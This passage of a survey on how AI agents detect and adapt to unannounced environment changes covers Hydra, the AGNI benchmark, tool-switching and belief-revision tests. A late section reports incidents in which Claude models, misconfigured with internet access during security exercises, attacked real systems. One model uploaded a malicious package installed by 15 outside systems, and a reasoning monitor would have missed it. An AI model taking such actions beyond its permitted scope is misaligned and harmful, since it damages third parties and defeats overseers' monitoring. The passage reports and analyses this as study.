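| Ask the ward about the order | The ward has withdrawn it | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Key in the code and swipe again | The door opens | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Swipe a third badge, known to be valid | The door opens | 0.09 | 0.44 |

The robot should ask the ward first. If the order stands, the probabilities become 0.4 for a stuck sensor, 0.2 for expired badges and 0.4 for a new code. The robot can then choose its next test in the same way.

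The most informative test isn't always the best one to run. Asking the ward may take ten minutes when the robot has five, and several wrong codes may lock the keypad. The robot also gains nothing by telling two explanations apart if it would call a porter in either case. And the calculation covers only the listed hypotheses, which don't include a spill, so it can't show the value of looking through the window to check for one.

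### Hydra

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes Hydra, an agent that detects a change, locates it and repairs its own model. Its planning language can represent continuous quantities, such as speed, and events the agent doesn't control. Hydra has three monitors to detect changes, although not every version uses all three.

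- The object monitor reports anything that the agent can't confidently classify as a known type.
- The plan monitor simulates the plan in the agent's model and compares the simulation with what happened.
- The reward monitor uses a neural network, trained before the change, to predict the reward for each action, and measures how wrong the prediction was.

The plan monitor's result is an inconsistency score,

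C = (1/n) Σᵢ γⁱ × dᵢ

where n is the length of the recorded run, dᵢ is the distance between the expected and observed states at step i, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Sensor noise and rounding errors accumulate during a run, so the score gives later differences less weight. Suppose the courier records three states, before the lift ride, after it and after the swipe. Only the last differs from its prediction, by one fluent. With γ at 0.9, the score is 0.9² / 3 = 0.27.

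The score alone can't show which part of the model is wrong, because an expired badge would give the same score as a new door code. Once the score reveals a problem, Hydra locates it by trying out repairs. Each basic edit raises or lowers one number in the model by a fixed step. Hydra simulates the plan again under each edited model, checks whether the score has fallen, and builds on the most promising edits, favoring short repairs. It stops when the score drops below a threshold.

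One test of Hydra used CartPole++, a simulation in which the agent has to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart in one of four directions. After seven rounds, the cart became ten times heavier. In one run, Hydra repaired its model by raising the cart's mass from 1 to 10 and changed nothing else. This repair matched the real change exactly, and an engineer can read it directly from the model.

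Searching over every combination of edits took 19 seconds, while a version that changed only one quantity at a time took 1.34 seconds on average. Mohan and colleagues justify this restriction by arguing, as in machine diagnosis, that if faults are independent, two at once are far less likely than one. But faults can have a common cause, as with the two badges from one batch, and a courier with this restriction would never consider that both had expired.

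The agents got no warning of the changes in these tests.

| Task | Change | Hydra's result |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole++ | The cart becomes ten times heavier | Fell to about 40 percent of full reward, then recovered almost completely in as few as six rounds |
| Science Birds, a version of *Angry Birds* | Gravity becomes stronger | Recovered by round 28, after a change in round 7 |
| PogoStick, a crafting task in *Minecraft* | Trees yield more logs | Corrected its model after one round and raised its average score from about 10,000 to 15,000 |

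In PogoStick, the old plan still worked, so an agent that looked for a fault only after failing would have missed the opportunity. Hydra noticed that it had more logs than it expected.

In CartPole++, Mohan and colleagues also tested a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns the value of each action by trial and error. It fell to about 20 percent and took 300 rounds to reach about 40 percent. We can infer little about current systems from this comparison, because deep Q-networks date from 2013. The comparison also favors Hydra, because its developers chose changes they expected it to handle and had already listed the cart's mass, gravity and the number of logs as quantities it could repair. Hydra had to find the right item on a short list, which is much easier than finding an unlisted cause.

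Hydra also covers only part of the courier's problem. It adjusts numbers, so it can't add "code entered" to the preconditions for swiping. The agent's goals and available actions were fixed in all three test environments, so the experiments don't show whether Hydra could tell a changed rule from a withdrawn order.

### Agents from Tufts, and tests hidden from the builders

A group at Tufts University developed another series of agents. Muhammad and colleagues built the first to detect, characterize and accommodate novelties in a crafting task by reasoning with explicit knowledge. Mohan and colleagues note that this agent could directly observe the changes it faced.

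*RAPid-Learn* added learning for cases that the agent's explicit knowledge doesn't cover. In one test, the crafting table catches fire and the agent can no longer use it. The planner has no predicate for fire, but the raw sensor data include whether the fire is burning. The agent uses reinforcement learning to find a sequence of actions that gets it past the obstacle, and can then return to its plan. A courier built this way might learn to press the keypad without having a term for a code.

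In 2024 Shivam Goel and others combined these approaches in *A neurosymbolic cognitive architecture framework for handling novelties in open worlds*. "Neurosymbolic" means the agent uses both neural networks and explicit symbols. Its planner predicts what each action should do, and a failed prediction signals a possible novelty. The agent can then reason about what might have changed, explore to find out more, or learn a new way of acting when reasoning isn't enough. This agent, too, was tested in simulations resembling *Minecraft*.

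According to Tufts University's *AI capable of handling the unexpected*, Eric Kildebeck and Stephen Goss of the University of Texas at Dallas carried out the evaluation. The tests included novelties that the developers had not seen, which matters because a developer who knows that the cart will get heavier can put its mass on the list of repairable quantities. Kildebeck and Goss co-authored the paper, so the evaluation was separate from development but not fully independent.

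In *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, Thai, Soni and colleagues (2023) had a third party test their agent in *Monopoly*. They report that it detected and accommodated novelties at high rates, including changes to the rules and to the actions available to it. Hydra could not be tested on these two kinds of change in its environments.

A change hidden from the builders may still not be novel to the agent, so Goel and colleagues recommend comparing the agent with others of similar ability that have no special methods for handling novelty. If they all cope equally well, the test shows little about those methods. Even with this comparison, a good score shows only that the agent succeeded. An evaluator has to inspect the agent's model to learn whether it found the cause.

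These agents are mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do. More recent researchers, such as Singh and colleagues, study general-purpose language models. The assumptions of these models are implicit, and the models often encounter evidence of a change without diagnosing its cause. The older agents are still useful for studying diagnosis because their models are explicit, so researchers can see which part an agent identified as wrong.

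### False alarms and missed changes

The table of hypotheses assumed that a working badge reader never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that it misreads 2 percent of swipes at random. A courier that visits 50 doors a day and begins a diagnosis after every failure will have about one false alarm a day. If it waits for three failures in a row, the probability of a false alarm at each door is

0.02³ = 0.000008

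which is about one every seven years. When the door has really changed, waiting costs only two extra swipes. But if each attempt were a weekly delivery, the robot would take three weeks to react.

Peng and colleagues describe the same difficulty with dice. If a game's dice have changed, the agent may not be able to tell from a single roll, so it has to keep watching until it is confident that the probabilities have shifted. In Science Birds, Hydra reacts immediately to an unknown object, but otherwise waits until its plan or reward monitor has exceeded its threshold in more than three rounds in a row.

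The thresholds are also a compromise, and Hydra's designers set them by hand. The planning model for CartPole++ is accurate, so they could use a threshold of 0.009. The model for Science Birds is often wrong even when nothing has changed. They used a different score there, with a threshold of 10, and a small change could go unnoticed among the usual errors.

Hydra's reward monitor works well only for changes that affect rewards. Mohan and colleagues measured the probability that it would give a higher score to a randomly chosen case with a change than to one without, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The monitor achieved 0.909 when gravity stopped acting on the birds, but only 0.528 for a storm that pushed them off course and 0.536 for a new type of orange bird.

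The object monitor also missed the orange bird, because it classified the bird as a familiar red one. This is an ignored novelty in the 2020 framework for theories of novelty. The mistake did no harm, since the agent could still play. Similarly, when gravity in CartPole++ rose from 9.81 to 20, Hydra kept balancing the pole without attempting a repair. An agent doesn't need to correct every error in its model, but an error that is harmless in one task may matter in the next.

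### Repairs that work for the wrong reason

A repair based on a single run can be wrong, and more evidence may reveal the error. When Hydra's pushes in CartPole++ became four times as strong, Hydra sometimes made an incorrect repair first and corrected it in later rounds.

Other mistakes are harder to detect because the wrong repair makes the right predictions. Suppose the birds in Science Birds start to fall short of their targets. Without air resistance, a bird launched at speed v and angle θ follows the path

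y = x tan θ − gx² / (2v² cos² θ)

where x is the distance it has travelled horizontally, y is its height and g is the strength of gravity. Only the ratio g/v² affects the path, so doubling gravity has the same effect on it as dividing the launch speed by about 1.41. Gravity and launch speed are both on Hydra's list for this game, and its score compares the bird's greatest height and which pigs survived. A repair to the wrong quantity could therefore aim the bird correctly. The error would matter once timing did, for example with a moving target, because the two repairs predict different flight times. In the actual test, Hydra did adjust gravity.

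An agent can also recover without working out why it failed. In one Science Birds level, hitting the lower pig makes a platform collapse, and the falling blocks protect the upper pig. When Hydra fails repeatedly, it moves the first task on its list to the end. It therefore shot the upper pig first and succeeded about half the time, while a version that couldn't reorder its tasks failed completely. Hydra had learned nothing about platforms, but reordering happened to help because there were only two pigs and one of the two orders worked.

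The courier could do the same by always calling a porter to the lab door. Its deliveries would resume, but its record would not show whether the badge, the code or a spill had been the problem. This may be acceptable as long as a porter is available.

An agent should recognize when none of its repairs fits. When gravity in CartPole++ reached 80, nothing could keep the pole up, but Hydra kept attempting repairs. The search, as Mohan and colleagues write it, ends only when a repair brings the score below the threshold, so the agent never concludes that its list of repairs is inadequate. A designer could add a time limit and have the robot report which explanations it had ruled out. If it had ruled out problems with the badges, sensor, code and order, a technician would know to look behind the door.

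## Language-model agents facing changes they are not told about

Hydra stores its estimate of the cart's mass as a number that an engineer can read and a repair can change. The assumptions of a language-model agent are instead spread across its weights, which are the billions of numbers the model acquired in training, and its context, which is the text it is currently working from. The context includes the user's instructions, the model's earlier reasoning and the output of its commands. A program called a harness runs those commands and adds the results to the context.

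Suppose a language-model agent plans to save a report in a certain folder. It assumes that it can write to the folder, but this assumption may not appear in its context, and nobody can look it up in the weights. The agent therefore has no belief set to contract and no list of rules to edit. Its weights normally stay fixed during a task, and its context mostly grows. If a command fails because the folder is read-only, the error message is added to the context, which may still contain the plan to save the report there. Nothing like the AGM postulates determines whether the message or the plan has more influence on what the agent does next.

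Language models have a much larger vocabulary than the courier robot. A model trained on text about keypads, expired badges and chains of custody can describe all of them, so a missing term is unlikely to explain why it fails at a coded door. Research on these agents is mostly about whether they notice a change, work out which assumption has failed and do something different.

### Breaking one assumption at a time

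AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), a system Singh and colleagues presented in September 2026, breaks an assumption behind a successful run. It changes only the task's environment and leaves the instruction and the grader, a script that checks the result, unchanged.

1. A solver, GPT-5.5, attempts the original task several times. AGNI discards the task if every attempt fails.
2. GPT-5.5 then reads these attempts and lists what they took for granted, such as the installed version of a program.
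3. It proposes changes that would make one of these assumptions false. A change can affect what the agent observes, how it can act, what it is allowed to do or how the environment responds.
4. AGNI builds the changed environment and a new reference solution. It keeps the change only if the new solution works and the original one fails.
5. The solver attempts the changed task. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds, every successful attempt adapted to the change, and none cheated the grader.

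The fourth step rules out changes that don't matter and, together with the fifth, changes that make the task impossible. An agent then faces each task in three versions. Let P_base be its success rate in the original environment and P_novel its rate in the changed one. P_disc is its rate in the changed environment when the instruction describes the change but gives no advice on what to do about it. Then

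adaptation gap = P_base − P_novel

recovery fraction = (P_disc − P_novel) / (P_base − P_novel)

If an agent succeeds on 90 percent of the original tasks, 60 percent of the changed tasks, and 80 percent of the changed tasks when told about the change, its adaptation gap is 30 points. Telling it recovers 20 of those points, so its recovery fraction is two thirds.

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on tasks from three collections. On 140 pairs of tasks from the largest collection, the average success rate fell from 84.1 to 53.4 percent.

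| Model | Original tasks (%) | Changed tasks (%) | Share of successes lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 34 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 63 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 51 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 63 |

The averages on the other two sets fell from 63.6 to 37.6 percent and from 56.2 to 39.8 percent. Models that did well on the original tasks did not always adapt well. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the changes but more than 12 points lower than both afterward.

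The differences between models are more informative than the size of the average drop, which partly reflects how AGNI selects its tasks. AGNI discards every change under which the original solution still works, so the remaining changes are more disruptive than typical ones. The selection also favors GPT-5.5, because every changed task is one that GPT-5.5 has solved at least once. The other models still interacted with the changed component in at least 90 percent of their runs, so the changes were relevant to them too. Stronger models have since appeared, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so these success rates don't describe the best current models.

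### Where the weaker models stop

To find out where adaptation fails, Singh and colleagues had a judge based on GPT-5.5 label each turn of the runs on changed tasks. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached each stage for two of the models.

| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the change | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5 | 55.3 |
| Revised its strategy | 77.5 | 47.1 |

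Grok and GPT-5.5 recognized equally often that something had changed. After recognizing a change, Grok never reached a diagnosis in about three in ten runs, compared with about one in forty for GPT-5.5. Weaker models more often retried an approach that had already failed. They also spent less than one extra turn on the changed tasks on average, while the three models that adapted best spent between 1.4 and 2.2. GPT-5.5 judged its own runs as well as the others, which may have biased the results in its favor, but its much higher success rate supports the same conclusion.

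When the instruction described the change, agents recovered 71.7 percent of the lost performance on average, with individual models ranging from 59.2 to 82.1 percent. An agent that knows about the change from the start doesn't have to notice it, diagnose it or abandon a plan it has already begun, so the 71.7 percent can't be attributed to failure to notice alone. The unrecovered loss shows that some tasks are harder in the changed environment even for an agent that knows what is different.

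More reasoning between actions usually helped. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5 percent of the changed tasks at low reasoning effort and 61.9 percent at high effort. Kimi-2.6 solved the most at medium effort, 74.7 percent, and 70.8 percent at high effort.

### Training on changed environments

Singh and colleagues also tried to train a model to adapt. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on different mixtures of tasks, and tested it on tasks that were not in the training data.

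| Training | Original tasks (%) | Changed tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 |
| Original tasks only | 56.9 | 11.1 |
| Half original tasks, half changed versions of other tasks | 56.2 | 27.6 |
| The same tasks in original and changed versions | 59.8 | 29.5 |
| As in the previous row, and the model labels the purpose of each action | 64.3 | 37.9 |

Training on original tasks alone made the model much better at those tasks but only slightly better at adapting. Adding changed environments to the training more than doubled its success on changed tasks without reducing its success on the original ones. In the last row, the model had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Rewarding particular patterns of labels added less than one point in two versions, and in a third it cut success on changed tasks to 25.1 percent.

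The training method also matters. With a different method, ECHO, training on original tasks alone raised success on changed tasks to 26.3 percent, close to what the first method achieved by training on changed environments. AGNI generated the changes in both the training and test tasks, so the results show that a model can learn to handle new examples of the kinds of change AGNI produces, but not that it can handle whatever a real workplace might change. Even the best version did about 26 points worse on changed tasks than on original ones.

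### Overlooking a solution in plain view

A change can also create an opportunity without making the old plan fail, as when lava became harmless in Balloch's grid world. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents take obvious opportunities of this kind. The researchers put a complete solution in each task's environment, either as a file called "solution.sh" or as a documented command. They recorded how often the agent came across the solution and how often it opened, ran or called it.

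| Benchmark | Came across the solution (% of runs) | Interacted with it (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81 | 37–50 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 53–98 | 6–17 |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in apps) | over 90 | under 7 |

The ranges cover three models: GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning. In 97.5 percent of its AppWorld runs, GPT-OSS-120B read a help page saying that a certain command "returns the complete solution to this task", but it called the command in 0.5 percent of runs.

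Engländer and colleagues used another model to classify the agents' reasoning in the runs where they left the solution alone. In the great majority, the reasoning never mentioned the solution. The researchers found no run in which an agent rejected it as suspicious, although a cautious agent might have suspected a trap or thought that copying the answer would be cheating. The agents could use the solution, since they succeeded much more often when the researchers put it directly into the prompt.

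Higher reasoning effort raised GPT-OSS-120B's interaction rate on Terminal-Bench from 11 to 37 percent. On SWE-Bench, agents given a special tool for editing files solved more tasks but were less likely to use a solution they had come across. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with the tool start editing straight away, when they would otherwise have had to look around first. They also tried three kinds of fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) to make agents use what they found, including one in which files disappeared and reappeared partway through a task, but none worked. They suggest that training data may cause the problem, because the expert runs that models learn from hardly ever include anything that conflicts with the expert's plan.

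GPT-OSS-120B was also one of the weakest adapters in the AGNI tests, so stronger models might do better here. Still, the experiment explains why an agent can act as if decisive evidence in its context were absent. An observation may have no effect on the agent's reasoning if it doesn't answer a question the agent was already asking.

### Tools that stop working without notice

Psychologists test mental flexibility with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person learns a rule for sorting cards and the examiner then changes the rule without saying so. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts the idea to agents that choose among redundant tools. In the main experiment, an agent handles 90 turns of scheduling requests using three groups of tools, all described as doing the same job. Only one group works at a time, and the working group can change after turns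 15, 40 and 65. The only sign of a change is that calls to the old group start to fail.

Ye's main measure, set-shifting accuracy, multiplies together the share of calls that went to the working group after each change:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × ... × sₖ

If an agent sends half its calls to the working group after each of two changes, its Φ score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An agent can get this score and still complete every task, because a call to a second group counts as a mistake under Φ even when the agent also calls the right one.

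GPT-5.5 behaved much like this. Its average Φ was only 0.14, but it usually kept the working group among the several it called. When the first change after turn 40 moved to a group that had never worked before, it completed 87 percent of the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a higher average Φ, 0.25, but it tended to settle on one group and keep calling it after it stopped working, and it completed only 39 percent in the same situation. Calling every group wastes time and money, but it protects the agent against a change it hasn't noticed.

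Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure.

| Model | Φ without the instruction | Φ with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The instruction doesn't specify when a change happens or which group works afterwards. The two stronger models could evidently switch when a tool failed, but they did so consistently only when told to. The instruction made little difference to the two weaker models. To write such an instruction, a designer must expect that tools may fail, but doesn't need to know which ones.

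### Hidden rules that drift

Worsening results are a less obvious sign of change than a failed tool call. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can discover a hidden rule and then realize from worsening results that the rule has changed. The agent sees a series of cases, each described by several numbers, and chooses one of four actions of increasing strength. It might, for example, decide how urgently to service a machine from its temperature, vibration and age. Before each batch of cases, the agent can make up test cases and see how good each action would be. Partway through, without notice, one factor in the rule is replaced by another, and the effect of a third is reversed. High vibration might then call for a weaker response instead of a stronger one.

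Scores run from 0 for random choices to 100 for perfect ones. Of the eight models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best with 67.3, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 61.9. Six models had learned enough to score above chance before the change. They lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after it, and in the last two batches they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

The agents also reported what they thought the rule was, once just before the change and once at the end. In 36.3 percent of the episodes that could be compared, the two reports were identical. Reversals were harder to identify than replacements. In 17.7 percent of episodes, an agent identified the replaced factor but missed the reversal, while the opposite happened in 4.1 percent. To spot a reversal, an agent has to question a factor it has correctly identified as relevant.

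When Wang and colleagues required agents to run a minimum number of tests, the average number of distinct test cases rose from 33.9 to 53.8, but scores fell by 2 points. Letting agents keep the results of earlier cases in their context raised scores by 9.4 points on average. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, did worse with these results. It ran far fewer tests of its own and may have relied on results from before the change. The agents could apparently learn from good evidence, but were poor at choosing tests that would produce it and at recognizing when old evidence no longer applied.

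Deployed agents may face several kinds of change at once. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) combined hidden rules, noisy observations, spreading hazards and sudden shifts in a grid game where the agent must collect three keys and leave through a door. None of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded in more than half of the games at any grid size. The game was also designed to make the agent's movements less reliable after 100 steps. Successful games by the four stronger models took between 23 and 85 steps on average, so most of them probably ended before this change occurred. The main results therefore provide little evidence about whether agents notice changes in their own abilities.

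### Keeping the evidence or only the conclusions

An agent that has discovered a new rule needs to remember it for the next task. It can keep a full record of what happened or write a summary of what it learned. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using 20 text games with deliberately strange rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. The rules stay fixed, but they contradict what a language model has learned in training, so the agent starts with wrong beliefs about the game and has to correct them over five or ten rounds.

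With Kimi K3 as the model, adding the complete record of earlier rounds to the context worked at least as well on every measure as four methods that turned experience into lessons, prompts or routines. With Claude Opus 5, the results were mixed, and a method that rewrote its own prompt scored highest. Full records have the advantage that an agent can reinterpret them. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one agent responded to a single failed combination by writing itself a rule to avoid many others, one of which would have worked. As with a belief set that doesn't record reasons, the summary no longer showed how little evidence supported the rule.

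Using the same harness, two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, reached average best scores of 80.1 and 76.2 out of 100 on these games. The best of the 21 to 30 students who played each game averaged 84.3, and the top five averaged 75.1. The students varied their approach more between rounds than the agents did. After a round that went worse than the one before, the top three students set a new personal best in the next round 33 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for agents.

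The harness also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5's average best score rose from 74.5 to 81.8 when Li and colleagues switched it from a general-purpose harness to Claude Code, which Anthropic designed for its own models. Results like these measure a model together with its harness, so a poor score doesn't necessarily mean the model can't adapt.

### Giving a language model explicit rules

Another approach is to give the agent the explicit rules it lacks. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, leave the language model unchanged and store what it learns about its environment in a separate list. Each entry has the form

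C ∧ A ⇒ Y

meaning that if condition C holds and the agent takes action A, it will observe Y. For example, if the agent is holding the blue key, using it on the door will open the door. This is much like a planner's action rule with its preconditions and effects, and a single observation can show that it is false.

1. The agent forms a hypothesis when a prediction fails, or when something it doesn't know would affect its next decision. It can hold several rival hypotheses at once.
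2. It tests the hypothesis through later events or through an experiment, having fixed beforehand which results would count for and against it.
3. The hypothesis becomes a rule that can guide plans once it has support from at least two sets of objects in at least two episodes. The event that suggested it doesn't count.
4. Counterexamples narrow the rule. If too little support remains, the rule loses its influence on plans, and if none remains after repeated counterexamples, the agent retires it.

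The system keeps all the evidence for each rule, as a truth maintenance system keeps justifications, so an engineer can trace why a rule gained or lost influence.

Wang and colleagues tested EvoBelief in a grid world with a locked door and three keys. The red key matches the door but never works. The blue key works for the first 20 episodes and the green key for the next 20, but the agent is not told about the switch. The comparison agent used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but could not learn rules. The table shows the percentage of episodes each agent solved before and after the switch.

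| What the task requires | No learned rules | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|
| Find the right key | 48.3, then 50.0 | 83.3, then 78.3 |
| Also shut the door and empty its hands before lifting a box | 0, then 0 | 61.7, then 95.0 |
| Also operate the door a second time with empty hands | 1.7, then 0 | 78.3, then 81.7 |

In one recorded series, the old rule failed in episodes 21 and 22, the agent started succeeding again in episode 24, and it had confirmed a rule about the green key by episode 26. The episodes lasted at most 24 steps each, so this took fewer than 150 steps, compared with WorldCloner's 980,000 after a change of key. The tasks and the standards for recovery differ, but the gap is probably due in part to EvoBelief, like the courier, having no policy to retrain.

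When the agent could not run experiments, it solved almost no episodes. Letting a rule guide plans after its first supporting observation, without independent confirmation, made little difference. That version solved 68.3 percent of episodes, compared with 69.6 percent for the full system, which Wang and colleagues report as a null result. In this grid world an action always has the same effect in the same circumstances, so one clear observation is usually enough. Confirmation ought to matter more where observations are unreliable, such as when a badge reader sometimes misreads a valid badge, but the experiment doesn't test this.

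EvoBelief also reintroduces an old limitation. In the grid world, ordinary code builds the rules from structured records of each step, using terms that the designers chose. The rules can therefore refer only to what those records contain, even though the language model may have a word for nearly everything.

### When the instructions themselves are wrong

In these experiments, the only consequence of failure is a lost task. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models got into real organizations' systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

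In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet and uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout, its written reasoning described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of output from the run, without the rest of the context, to separate copies of the same model, which judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labeled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 percent of its actions. It could evidently interpret the evidence correctly in isolation, but not in the context of the exercise.

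Its answers also changed as the run went on. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding on the upload, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88 percent of its answers. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, it did so in only about 15 percent, although the evidence had kept accumulating.

The model seems to have treated the statement that there was no internet access like a core belief in screened revision, though no one had marked it as protected. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model treated the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise.

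A false belief does not fully explain the upload, however. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, after adding evidence that its target was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Adding a line that stated outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, though in 22 percent of runs it searched for a simulated alternative.

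Reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch became less effective as the model took more turns. The model stopped in 90 percent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40 percent when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". It is consistent with the difficulty agents have revising beliefs in a growing context, where their latest actions can outweigh a correction that is still in it.

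Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the exercise covered it. An unreleased research model tested whether its surroundings were real and at first reached the wrong conclusion. It stopped when it realized the mistake, but in most reruns it kept going. In a simulated replication, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after writing that their environment was simulated. That was true in the replication, so these rates may not predict how they would behave on real systems.

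Anthropic had first disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It thought then that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. An engineer can find out what the courier believes about the lift by reading its belief base. For Mythos 5, Anthropic had to compare reruns, answers to questions and measurements of the network's internal activity, and it still could not establish whether the model's stated belief was entirely genuine. The same uncertainty affects monitoring. Anthropic tested a program that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident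 because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

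## Language-model agents told of new facts and new goals

Singh and colleagues found that telling an agent about a change helps but doesn't solve the problem. An agent that reads "the lift is out" still has to work out which of its conclusions depended on the lift, drop those and keep the rest. If it reads "the ward no longer wants the sample", it also has to decide whether the writer is entitled to cancel the order.

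### Tests of belief revision in text

Researchers use short passages to test how models handle new facts. A model reads some premises and draws a conclusion. It then reads another sentence, which may or may not undermine the conclusion, and answers again. The test needs both kinds of sentence, because otherwise a model could do well by always changing its answer or by never changing it.

*Belief Revision* (Bryan Wilie and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test of this kind, Belief-R. One item begins with two premises: a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and she has one. The model should conclude that she will study late there. A third premise then states that she will study late there if the library stays open. This suggests that the library might close, so the model should now answer that she may or may not study there. In a matching item, the third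 premise is that she will study there if she has textbooks to read, which gives no reason to doubt the conclusion.

Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models, all now out of date, on items where a model should change its answer and items where it should not. They averaged each model's accuracy on the two kinds of item. The best models scored about 50 percent, the same as a model that always started with the correct answer and never changed it. Models that did better on one kind of item usually did worse on the other.

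The expected answers in Belief-R come from human judgments and depart from strict logic. The first two sentences imply that she will study late in the library, so they also imply the third, that she will do so if the library stays open. Under AGM, learning the third sentence should therefore change nothing. People take it as a hint that the first rule has an unstated exception. But the question asks what "necessarily" follows, so an answer that ignores the hint is partly defensible.

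### Dropping a conclusion along with one of its reasons

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, avoid this ambiguity by stating the rules. In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, so the model chooses B. The researchers then withdraw B's priority, but B is still the right choice if B also has the highest score.

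They tested ten open-weight models on this task and on three existing problem sets. bAbI requires tracking a changing situation, while FOLIO and ProofWriter require logical inference. The table shows average accuracy after the withdrawal, both when the models answered directly and when they wrote a short piece of reasoning first.

| Task | Answer should stay, direct (%) | Answer should change, direct (%) | Stay, with reasoning (%) | Change, with reasoning (%) |
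|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

Every model had chosen the right candidate before the withdrawal. Some of the written reasoning suggests a likely cause of the errors. When a candidate loses its priority, the model sometimes rules that candidate out entirely and picks the better of the other two. This produces a wrong answer exactly when the original choice should stand. Qwen3-14B's results fit that pattern closely, at 100 percent correct when the answer should change and 17.1 percent when it should stay. A truth maintenance system would not make this mistake, because it keeps a belief that still has another justification.

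Asking models to review the remaining evidence raised their accuracy on answers that should stay the same by only 3.2 points on average. Fine-tuning on examples of the same task raised it by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. But models fine-tuned only on choosing candidates improved by just 2 to 6 points on the other three tasks, so they may mostly have learned how to handle that one kind of problem.

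### Keeping a conclusion that new evidence defeats

Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, distinguishes three faults: inertia, when a model keeps an answer it should change; over-flipping, when it changes an answer it should keep; and retreating into "uncertain". The study is very small, with 20 or 30 short episodes per model and no model larger than about four billion parameters, but it shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "uncertain" after every edit and so got some episodes right by accident. Qwen3-1.7B was right every time Dhanda added support for a conclusion, but failed every time Dhanda removed support or added a fact that defeated the conclusion.

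*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models of various sizes on conversations about invented things, so that the models could not rely on remembered facts. A conversation might start with a rule that kitylus are normally deraw, introduce a kitylu, and later reveal that it is an exception. For turns where the model already accepted a conclusion, the table shows the difference, in percentage points, between its accuracy after supporting evidence and its accuracy after evidence that defeated the conclusion. "Inheritance" covers properties that pass from a category to its subcategories unless something blocks them.

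| Model | Rules with exceptions | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 1 | 7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 |

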